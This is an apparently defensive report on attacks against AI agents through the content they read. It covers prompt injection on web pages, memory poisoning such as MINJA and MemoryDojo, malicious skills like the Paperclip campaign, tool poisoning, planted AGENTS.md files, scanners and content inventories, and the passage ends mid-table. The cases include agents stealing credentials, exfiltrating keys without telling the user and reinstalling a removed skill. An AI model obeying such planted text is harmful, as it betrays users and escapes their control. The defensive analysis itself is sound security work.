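Google first searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless quotations in research papers and security blogs. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious text and whether it looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

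Many of the remaining instructions were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages tried to steal data, and several contained commands to delete files on a user's machine. These looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

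Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google gave no absolute count, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Three months is also too short a period to establish a long-term trend.

The count leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email. A search that starts from known phrases can miss attacks with new wording, and it will not find a page that simply states a false fact. The count also does not measure how many AI systems read the hostile pages or obeyed them. Google's measurement is good evidence that people are trying these attacks, but a poor basis for estimating the risk to any one company. An attacker who wants data from a particular firm can email instructions to it, and so has little reason to leave them on a public page.

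### How memory makes an attack last

A false memory planted by an attacker can do harm repeatedly. If an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices copied to a certain address, an agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that saves the statement as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user of a shared agent. It targets agents that store past questions with their own reasoning and retrieve similar records as worked examples. In the paper's medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now under patient B. The agent follows the remark in its reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the remark,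 until the memory holds an ordinary question about patient A followed by reasoning that leads to patient B's records. A genuine user who asks about patient A may then get the wrong prescription.

Dong and colleagues tested their attack on agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They got their records into the agents' memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the attack then produced the intended reasoning in 76.8% of cases. They assumed that all users share one memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or find another way in.

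An attacker can use a document to alter an assistant's memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, gave assistants ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with added text meant to plant a false memory about the user. The attacker had no access to the memory or to any later conversation. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 95%. The attack worked much less often on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least in the 200 tests about an agent's actions, where it succeeded 15 times. When a later session retrieved a false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

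After a conversation, some assistants use a separate program to select what to remember. A filter that checks only the live conversation may therefore miss it when this program stores a hostile sentence as a fact.

### The same two conditions in memory

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark among them that tested attacks spanning several sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), published that November, is a detailed benchmark of such attacks. It adds hostile text to the result of a single tool call, then has the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. All the runs below used GPT-5.6 Luna, with hostile text that another model had refined for each memory system.

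| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the hostile text | Later tasks in which it returned the text | Attack success when it did | Attack success over all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so the retrieval and generation conditions apply to memories as well as documents. Graphiti always stored the hostile text but returned it much less often than the other systems, because it answers a search with short facts about how things are related rather than with the stored episode. An organisation that checked only what Graphiti had saved would therefore overestimate the danger. Most of the danger arises outside the session with the poisoned tool result, so monitoring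 only that session would miss it.

Some agents load their saved memory without a retrieval step. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes one, Hermes, that loads its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, so a hostile note doesn't have to resemble the user's request to be loaded. The study found that agents that write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison, although doing so also helps them with long tasks.

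Older memories offer some protection by competing for retrieval. When each run of mixed tasks began with about 50 harmless earlier conversations, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Even a low success rate per task is a concern, because agents perform many tasks. With Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

### When an agent's output comes back as input

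MemoryDojo also traced where the hostile memories came from. Some were written in the session with the poisoned tool result. Others appeared later, when the agent retrieved the hostile text, acted on it, and saved a record of what it had done. The next search could then return that record as well.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues excluded retrieved memories from each new record, so hostile content could enter a new record only through the agent's own actions and replies. Even so, in 37% to 63% of the later tasks where a memory system returned hostile content, at least some of it came from these newer records. The agent may also mistake several records that agree for an established practice.

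Deleting the first bad entry may therefore not be enough. Whoever cleans the memory also has to find what the agent wrote under that entry's influence, including anything outside the memory. An agent might put the false claim into a report, the company might add the report to its search index, and another agent might retrieve it as an internal document. The survey of the runtime supply chain describes an extreme version, the "Viral Agent Loop", in which hostile text makes an agent pass the same text on to other agents. The text can spread this way without any flaw in the software's code.

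### How well current models resist

Developers have made progress against hostile instructions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of its browser test scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts on a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

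OpenAI's figures from August show why tests of direct attacks are a poor guide to how a model handles hostile instructions in the content it reads. When OpenAI's automated attacker posed as the user, it got GPT-5.6 Sol to fail about 0.05% of the time. When the instructions were in emails, web pages, files or tool results, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports significantly better resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Jailbreaks are a related problem, but resistance to them does not measure how the model treats a hostile email.

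These percentages come from each company's own test environments and do not measure the chance of a breach in practice. They also vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some test cases were probably much harder to break than others, and a low average success rate can include a few cases that are easy to break.

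In OpenAI's tests, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna was about 3%. In MemoryDojo, a test by outside researchers, Luna did what the attacker wanted in 21% to 25% of runs in the same session it first read the hostile text, even though nobody had yet refined that text. The tasks and the attackers' aims differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a company that connects Luna to its email should not use 3% in its threat model without testing its own tools and documents.

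Injection tests also don't cover plain false information, so a model could have a 0% attack success rate on all of them and still repeat the planted news item about Tim Cook.

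## Skills, tool descriptions and instruction files

Users install a skill so that the agent will follow it, and The Hacker News (2026) puts a skill's authority at roughly that of a prompt from the user. Obeying a skill is therefore intended behavior, whereas obeying an instruction in an email is a mistake that developers can train an agent to make less often. A model that is very good at ignoring injected instructions may still carry out a hostile skill.

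Of all the content an agent reads, skills are the most like software packages. Developers publish them under a name, registries list them, and users install and update them. Snyk, which sells security tools, has seen some of the same attacks on skills that were used against package registries between 2015 and 2020, such as look-alike names and malicious maintainers. But skills direct an agent mainly through prose, especially in the main file, SKILL.md. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues collected 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found code files in only about 10% of them. A security tool that reads only code files would have nothing to check in the rest.

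### The life of a skill

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign from July 2026 that exploited every step in a skill's life, from publication to update. The campaign mainly targeted users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool.

On July 2, someone copied the whole Paperclip project, including its skills, into a look-alike account on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. By July 5 the copied skills were on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers can impersonate a skill's author at publication because the name on a skill proves little about who wrote it. Publishing also takes an attacker very little effort. According to Snyk, someone publishing on ClawHub in early 2026 needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. Koi, another security firm, found 341 malicious skills there when the registry held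 2,857, and 824 by February 16, when it held more than 10,700. Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that 335 of the first 341 came from a single campaign.

After that campaign, ClawHub began scanning every skill automatically. It approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks those it considers malicious, as The Decoder reports. Any such review can only assess the text as it stands that day, and on July 5 the copied Paperclip skills were still identical to the genuine ones. Registries also differ in how much control they keep afterwards. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that ClawHub stores skills itself, while skills.sh lists skills kept in their authors' GitHub repositories. Authors can edit those repositories at any time.

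When users install a skill, they have little to judge it by except its name, its popularity and perhaps a scan result. By July 11, the Paperclip copies were eighth on the registry's trending list. But popularity can be faked. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) reports that Orca Security found anyone could inflate install counts on one prominent marketplace without logging in. Installing a skill with the same name as an existing one also replaced the old skill without warning.

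An agent first reads a short description of each installed skill and loads the full text only if the description fits the task. That text may direct the agent to other files. Loading files only when they are needed saves space in the model's context, but a reviewer who opens only the main file will miss the others. The Paperclip attacker left the main files describing legitimate tasks and put the hostile instructions in a separate setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent that followed the guide ran a program that collected access keys and other credentials and sent them to the attacker.

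The attacker added this guide on July 11, six days after the skills first appeared on the registry, so the hostile version kept the harmless one's name and install count. Similarly, right9ctrl made a few harmless changes to event-stream before the malicious one. Users may have little control over updates. In the marketplace that Orca studied, the update command updated every installed skill at once, so users could not update one skill without updating the rest.

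Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, on August 2. People who had already installed them had to delete their copies by hand, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports. Deleting a skill may not remove it for good. Zenity (2026) describes a different skill that contained instructions for the agent to change its own standing instructions, so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone removed it.

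The same attacker also published two ordinary software packages with credential-stealing code on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the hostile skills stayed up for 22 days. The comparison covers only one attacker and isn't quite fair, because the packages contained the malicious code while the skills only directed the agent to it. Still, it suggests that people don't watch skill registries as closely as they now watch new packages.

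### Text that changes after the review

The Paperclip attacker had to edit a file in the skill's repository, so a second scan might have caught the change. But if a skill sends the agent to an outside web page, an attacker can make that page malicious without changing the skill.

AIR, a security firm, demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars (marks of approval from users), and the collection accepted it after a few days. An Instagram advertisement then brought in marketers and designers. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe.

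In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) went through the file line by line. It contained instructions for the agent to treat Stitch's online documentation as the final authority, install the software if it was missing, and not trouble the user with the details. This is reasonable advice for a new tool that changes often, and Hoppe notes that an honest author could have written all of it. The only problem was that the web address belonged to AIR rather than Google.

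At first the address led to the genuine documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker could have used it to read files or reach a company's internal systems. Scanning the skill again would not have helped, because its text had not changed. The skill was still in the collection on September 23.

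AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that number, and The Hacker News points out that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The evidence for the method is much better. Hoppe found the skill and the record of its acceptance on GitHub. The security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and real attackers had been using the method for months.

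An attacker can also exploit a skill that someone else wrote. AIR later found 925 live skills with links to addresses that nobody owned any more. It registered the addresses, which it says gave it control of about 134,000 agents, according to *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Carlini and colleagues' attack on image datasets also used expired domains, but it had to replace many images, while an attack on an agent may need to replace only one page.

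Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar weakness in the registries' own links. They showed that an outsider could take over seven abandoned GitHub repositories that registries still listed, along with the 121 skills in them, one of which had more than 1,000 installs. They also found that 3,991 repositories listed on skills.sh no longer existed.

Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. The skill's author could avoid this by copying the page into the skill, so that the reviewer and the agent read the same text. But the copy would go out of date, which is a real drawback for a tool like Stitch.

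Pinning files in a repository to the reviewed version should prevent anyone from swapping them later. In September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents handled pinned plugins, which are add-ons that can contain both instructions and code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report installing the pinned version. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything.

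AIR reported the flaw to the companies in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code and OpenAI fixed it in Codex. Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired its Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Plugin4Shell was an ordinary bug that an agent avoids by comparing the hashes. Outside links are a harder problem because a live web page usually has no fixed version to pin.

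### Tool descriptions

A *tool server* is a service that offers tools to an agent, such as a search of a company's files, and describes them in text that the model reads. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. The model relies on the descriptions to decide which tool to use and how, so whoever runs the server can put text in front of the model even if the agent never uses the tool.

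A tool server goes through much the same steps as a skill. Its operator publishes it, perhaps under a misleading name, and a user connects it to an agent, perhaps without first reading its tool descriptions. Koc and colleagues warn that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this *tool poisoning*. For instance, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to consult another tool before every payment. The operator can also show honest descriptions until the user has approved the server and then change them, which researchers call a *rug pull*. If the server runs on the operator's computers, the user may have no file whose date or contents would reveal the change.

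Even an honest tool description leaves out much of what a reviewer would want to know. Bhardwaj notes that an MCP server declares what kind of input each tool takes and what it returns, but not what the server can do. A server that offers to search files might also run commands on the user's machine, and nothing in the protocol would reveal or prevent it.

### Instruction files in a folder

Coding agents also look for instruction files in the folder where they are working. An AGENTS.md file might tell the agent how to test a project or which code style to use. The project's developers write the file, other developers receive it when they copy the project, and the agent loads it when starting work there. Later changes to the file arrive with changes to the code.

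Each of these steps can fail. An attacker might write the whole project as bait, or contribute a small change to the file in a genuine project. The developer who copies the project may look only at the code. The file isn't installed separately, so nobody has to decide whether to trust it. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), a Google article on such files, warns that an agent may carry out the instructions in them as a first step in a task without the developer reading them.

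Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported on October 26 that a rogue AGENTS.md file among a user's downloads could trick AI agents into running malware. A downloads folder is a particularly bad source of instructions for an agent because it collects files from anyone who can persuade the user to click, whereas a project folder's files come from people the developer chose to trust.

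Settings files can do similar damage without containing any prose. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two that redirected Claude Code's traffic through outside servers, which could see the user's prompts and source code. Trent describes malware that writes itself into the settings of AI tools and runs again whenever a session starts. Uninstalling the package that delivered the malware does not remove it, because the settings are stored elsewhere.

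### How to read the counts

Most of the published numbers on hostile skills come from companies that sell protection against them.

| What somebody counted in 2026 | Reported scale | Who counted | Sells security products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February | 824 skills | Koi | Yes |
| Agents reached by the test skill in June | about 26,000 | AIR | Yes |
| Skills with links that AIR could take over | 925 skills, about 134,000 agents | AIR | Yes |
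| Skills in abandoned repositories | 121 skills | Holzbauer and colleagues | No, university researchers |
| Installs of the cloned Paperclip skills by August 2 | more than 1.7 million | skills.sh's counter, reported by Zenity Labs | Yes |

Zenity had a commercial interest in its research, since it launched a free scanning service on August 6, the day it announced the findings. That doesn't make its figure of 1.7 million installs false, and Zenity stated clearly that this was not a number of people. One person can account for several installs, and Zenity Labs added up the registry's counts for a whole family of skills that often referred to one another. Some of the installs date from before July 11, when the skills were still harmless. An agent that installed a hostile skill but never opened the setup guide may not have run the malicious program. If attackers can inflate the counter, as Orca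 found in one marketplace, the number of victims could be lower still.

The table counts victims, so it omits Plugin4Shell and the planted AGENTS.md file, which involve flaws that make an attack possible. For a threat model, the route an attack took is more useful than its reported size. A company that lets its staff install skills from a public registry is exposed to the Paperclip method whether the campaign reached a million machines or a thousand.

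### What scanners find and miss

Many registries and companies rely on scanners, programs that check a skill for signs of danger. Some compare its files with known malware, others search for risky patterns, and newer ones use a language model to assess the skill's instructions to an agent.

Scanner results vary widely. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on a third marketplace. Differences between the skills can't explain all of this variation, because scanners also disagree about the same skills. Koc and colleagues compared the results of three scanners on their ClawHub collection and found that only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three, while 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one.

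Part of the reason is that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, a Google service, mostly checks files for known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks what a skill asks the agent to do and how much authority it needs. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub judged only suspicious. But a language model, not a person, made those final judgements using the scanners' results, so the percentages do not measure accuracy.

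Most flags are probably false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues examined the repositories around 2,887 flagged skills, and only 0.52%, about 15, still looked malicious. Their score depends mainly on whether the repository's code and documentation match the skill. The Paperclip attacker had copied the entire genuine project, so the match would have been excellent, although the repository's newness would have counted against it. The 0.52% figure may therefore leave out attackers who are that thorough.

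*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test at the company Workloft. They ran SkillSpector, without its optional language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It raised 276 serious alerts. They read every one and found nothing malicious. Seven alerts were accurate but concerned known settings or old habits, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of these were about skills that quoted an attacker's typical phrases to tell the agent to ignore them. In an earlier Workloft test (Churchill, 2026, *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*), almost all the skills that the scanner advised against installing were official plugins.

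Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills of their own. A rule that blocked anything with a serious alert stopped nine of them, though SkillSpector's default verdict would have let four through. The same rule would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, or 38%.

Ten planted skills are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but suppose both percentages held in general. ClawHub judged 206 of the 67,453 skills malicious, about 3 in 1,000. Out of 1,000 skills, the rule would block two or three malicious ones and about 380 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked skills would be malicious. Alfred and Bob therefore treat a block as grounds for human review, not rejection. A company that installs a few skills a month could manage this, but a registry with tens of thousands would need many reviewers.

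Laboratory results can look much better. Bhardwaj tested the SkillFortify scanner on 540 skills, half of them malicious, and reports no false alarms and a combined accuracy score that implies it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. But the harmless skills came from curated clean sources, which may contain few of the awkward cases that confused SkillSpector, and malicious skills make up less than half of a real registry.

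Scanners also miss skills that a person would easily recognize as hostile. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a skill file that told the agent to send out passwords and keys under the pretext of maintenance, and not to tell the user. Nearly two months after the file became active, no security engine had flagged it. Scanners that look for the signatures of known malware often find nothing in such files, because the text is valid and contains no malicious program. Google's answer is to have a language model judge what the text means, and it sells this service.

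Attackers can also try to hide the text from reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on a study of 35,878 skills submitted for analysis, warns against treating a clean review as proof of safety. People are more likely to submit skills they already suspect, so the study can't establish how common hidden instructions are on the registries.

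Checking skills one at a time also misses harm that appears only when an agent uses several harmless-looking skills together. SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated this in 213 test cases.

Another approach is to run the skill and watch what the agent does. Zenity's service gives the skill to a live agent in a closed environment with fake credentials as bait, and records which sites the agent contacts and which files it opens. This can expose a skill that looks harmless but has the agent download something malicious. But it tests the skill only at one moment. In AIR's June test, the outside page held genuine documentation when the scanners examined the skill, so an agent that ran the skill that day would have installed the real Stitch software and done nothing suspicious.

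## Building an inventory of content sources

A scanner can check a skill only if someone knows the skill is there, and a company can't decide how far to trust a mailbox if nobody remembers that an agent reads it. Software teams handle this problem with inventories, which are a natural starting point for content too.

Imagine a furniture maker that uses a purchasing assistant. The assistant is an agent, built on a model from a large AI company, that answers staff questions about suppliers, checks invoices and handles routine correspondence. It can send email, change a vendor record, schedule a payment and save notes to its memory. It reads eight content sources:

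- vendor records, a database of suppliers' names, prices and bank details
- a shared mailbox that suppliers write to
- supplier invoices, which arrive as PDF files through an upload page
- a staff wiki with the company's purchasing rules
- web search
- one third-party skill for comparing quotes, from a public registry
- the tool descriptions of one tool server, which a courier company runs for tracking deliveries
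- its own memory

The courier's tool returns only a date and a status code, so the descriptions are the only prose the courier supplies.

### What an SBOM would show

In July 2026, CISA and its partners published the minimum elements that a conventional SBOM should record. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that they contain 17 data fields, up from seven in the 2021 version. Nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, signature, date and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, license, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components.

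The furniture maker's SBOM would list the assistant's mail library, its database driver and the software that connects to the tool server. But it could meet the standard without listing any of the eight content sources. The standard lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. The hash field is for executable files. So a skill that is just one page of prose, as many are, could go unlisted.

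Two of the guidance's rules are also useful for content. Authors must mark missing information and say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The list should be complete enough for readers to conclude that a newly reported flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them.

### What the G7 elements add

An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) is an SBOM extended to models, datasets and other parts specific to AI systems. CISA's guidance adds no elements for AI but refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The G7 document's elements are voluntary and fall into seven clusters.

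| Cluster | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The AIBOM's own author, version, date and signature |
| System level properties | The system's components, data flows, inputs, outputs and intended use |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training methods and license |
| Datasets properties | The identity, origin, content and sensitivity of datasets |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
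| Security properties | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The datasets cluster has ten elements: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and license. They cover datasets from the whole life cycle of the *model*, such as those for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. Provenance is the most useful element against poisoning. It covers where the data came from and how the developer collected it (by web crawling, for instance), processed it and labelled it. A buyer who learns that a model was trained on a web crawl at least knows that strangers could write to its training data.

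Sources that an assistant reads during use come under a different element, system data flow, which describes how data moves between parts of the system and to outside services. One of its examples is *web grounding*, or letting a model look things up on the web before it answers. The furniture maker could record under this element that its assistant searches the web, and could list the vendor database among the system's components.

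No element requires the author to state who can write to the database or the web pages. An author might add this under security controls, where the examples include access controls, but could leave it out and still fill in every element.

The working group also considered an element for how much an AI system can decide or do on its own. It recognised that this could help people assess the damage from a compromise, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. As a result, an assistant that can only summarise the shared mailbox and one that can also schedule payments might have very similar AIBOMs. This gap may not be permanent, since the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops, according to its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

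### Inventories designed for agents

Several research proposals cover what an agent reads and what it can do. One of the broadest, *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026), proposes a schema that refers to an existing SBOM or AIBOM for software and training data and adds fields for the agent itself. For retrieval, it records the sources, their trust labels, the sensitivity of the data and whether the system logs what it fetches. For memory, it records the type, the retention period and whether the system logs new entries. For authority, it records how independently the agent acts, how risky its tools are, what its credentials allow and which actions need a person's approval.

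Dutta and Moharir filled in the AgentRiskBOM schema for 13 open-source agents and checked it against 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as tool poisoning, memory leakage and missing approval. For each category, they listed the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 20.9% for an inventory like an AIBOM and 10.5% for one like an SBOM.

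The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because Dutta and Moharir wrote both the schema and the scenarios used to test it. To notice a risk of unsafe external actions, for example, a reviewer needs fields for a tool's side effects and for approval steps. Dutta and Moharir consider those fields important, so they included them in the schema and wrote scenarios that require them. Scenarios about vulnerable packages or poisoned training data would have favoured the older inventories. In the paper's coverage comparison, AgentRiskBOM scores only 0.5 out of 1 for software dependencies and 0 for dataset provenance. Dutta and Moharir call the scenarios a "coverage instrument" and do not claim to have measured resistance to attacks. Still, the 10.5% is fair evidence that an SBOM has no place to record most of these risks.

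Their test of changes over time has a similar weakness. They made 33 changes to the agents' files, such as adding a tool or switching off logging, and a program that compares versions caught every one. This was expected, because each change was to a field that the program compares. If someone opened the furniture maker's wiki to contractors without updating the file, the program would miss the change.

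The 13 completed files are more informative about the agents themselves. Dutta and Moharir scored each agent out of 100 on how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from its logs, hashes and other records. Coding agents did best, averaging 34.6, and retrieval agents, which depend most on other people's documents, did worst, averaging 21.0.

Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that focuses on what shapes an agent's behaviour at startup. It requires a hash of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a record of where the prompt came from. For each tool server, it has fields for the version, the permissions and the date of the last security review. An optional field holds a hash of the memory's initial state, but this goes out of date as soon as the agent saves a note. Chu provides a reference schema but no tool for generating the inventory.

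The security non-profit OWASP is drafting another format, the AgBOM. According to OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, it has entries for "knowledge" and "memory", with details such as their type and search settings. Other proposals each cover one kind of source. Bhardwaj describes a bill of materials for skills that records each skill's content hash, declared permissions and dependencies. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes one for tool servers, because an installed server's name and version don't show what is in the descriptions the agent reads.

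| What a reviewer wants to know | SBOM | G7 elements | AgentRiskBOM | Agent Bill of Materials | AgBOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | Ten elements | Link to an AIBOM | Fine-tuning data, optional | No |
| Documents fetched during use | No | General data flow | Sources, trust labels, logging | No | Name, schema, search settings |
| Memory | No | No separate element | Type, retention, logging | Hash of initial state, optional | Type, size, location |
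| What the agent can do | No | Considered and left out | Tools, autonomy, approvals | Tool permissions | Tools and capabilities |
| Who can write to each source | No | No | Trust labels, but no list of writers | Only the system prompt's origin | No |

The last row matters most for a threat model. A trust label records someone's conclusion about a source, and a later reviewer can't check it without knowing who could change the source at the time.

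Automated AIBOM generators do not fill this gap either. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that copies settings and results from the platform where developers train a model, and uses a language model to summarise the code and documentation. The researchers rated 59% of the 124 fields it produced for eight open-source projects as perfect and 32% as good. The copied settings were reliable, but the language model sometimes invented details. The paper also describes two older generators, one for public models and one for the training process. All three document how developers made a model, so none would list the furniture maker's mailbox.

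### A record for one source

A usable record for one content source needs nine fields. Here it is for the shared mailbox.

| Field | Question | Entry for the shared mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who in the company is responsible for this source? | Head of purchasing |
| Who can write | Who can change what the model reads, directly or through someone else? | Anyone who knows the address |
| Entry path | How does the content get from the source to the model? | Mail server, spam filter, text extraction, then a search of the last 90 days |
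| Update frequency | How often can it change? | At any moment |
| Review | Who or what checks it before the model reads it? | Spam and malware filters, but no person |
| Version or hash | What identifies the exact content the model read? | Message number and a hash of the extracted text |
| Systems that read it | Which AI systems use it? | Purchasing assistant |
| Reachable actions | What can those systems do after reading it? | Send email, change a vendor record, schedule a payment, save a memory |
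| Retention and logs | How long does the company keep the content, and what does it log? | Messages for two years; each message read, with the time and session |

Some of these fields are similar to those of an SBOM. The owner field differs from an SBOM's producer field because it names the person inside the company who has to answer questions about the source. The mailbox, for example, has one owner even though thousands of people wrote the messages in it.

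The second field is easy to fill in too narrowly. An access list for the vendor records would show only staff and the assistant. But if clerks copy new bank details from suppliers' emails, then suppliers, and anyone who successfully impersonates one, can influence what the assistant reads in those records. The inventory should list both as indirect writers.

The answers also need supporting evidence. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, tried out AIBOMs at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and found that many entries rested on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. They suggest recording the source of each answer, how confident the reviewer is in it, and when someone last answered the question. They also suggest accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. The furniture maker, for example, might write that the courier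 has not disclosed which of its employees can edit the tool server's descriptions.

A small company can keep these records in a spreadsheet. A larger one may want a format that its security tools can read, such as CycloneDX, one of the two widely used SBOM formats. CycloneDX already has entries for outside services, which record their addresses, which way data flows and whether the data crosses a trust boundary. Those entries could hold part of the record for web search or a tool server, but the company would still have to add the writers itself.

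### The purchasing assistant's inventory

The first table records where each source's content comes from and how it gets to the model.

| Source | Owner | Who can write | Entry path | Update frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor records | Finance | Finance and purchasing staff, the assistant, and indirectly suppliers | Database query | Daily |
| Shared mailbox | Purchasing | Anyone who knows the address | Mail server, filters, search | At any moment |
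| Supplier invoices | Finance | Suppliers with an upload account, and anyone who takes over such an account | Upload page, text extraction | Daily |
| Staff wiki | Operations | All employees, and contractors with an account | Search index, rebuilt each night | Daily |
| Web search | IT | Anyone who can publish a page that the search engine returns | Search service, page download, text extraction | At any moment |
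| Quote-comparison skill | IT | Its author, and whoever controls the pages it links to | Local folder, loaded when a task calls for it | When IT installs a new version; linked pages at any moment |
| Courier's tool descriptions | IT | The courier company | Tool server, at the start of each session | Whenever the courier chooses |
| Memory | Purchasing | The assistant, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Search of saved notes | During any session |

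The second table covers what the company checks and what evidence it keeps.

| Source | Review before the model reads it | Version or hash | Retention and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor records | A second employee approves changes to bank details by staff; none for changes by the assistant | Record number and change history | History for seven years; each record read |
| Shared mailbox | Spam and malware filters | Message number and text hash | Messages for two years; each message read |
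| Supplier invoices | Malware filter | Hash of the PDF and of the extracted text | Invoices for seven years; each invoice read |
| Staff wiki | None | Page revision number | All revisions; each passage retrieved |
| Web search | The search service's own filters | Hash of the text as read | Copies for 90 days; each page read |
| Quote-comparison skill | IT reads every file before installing it | Hash of the whole folder | Every installed version; each file loaded |
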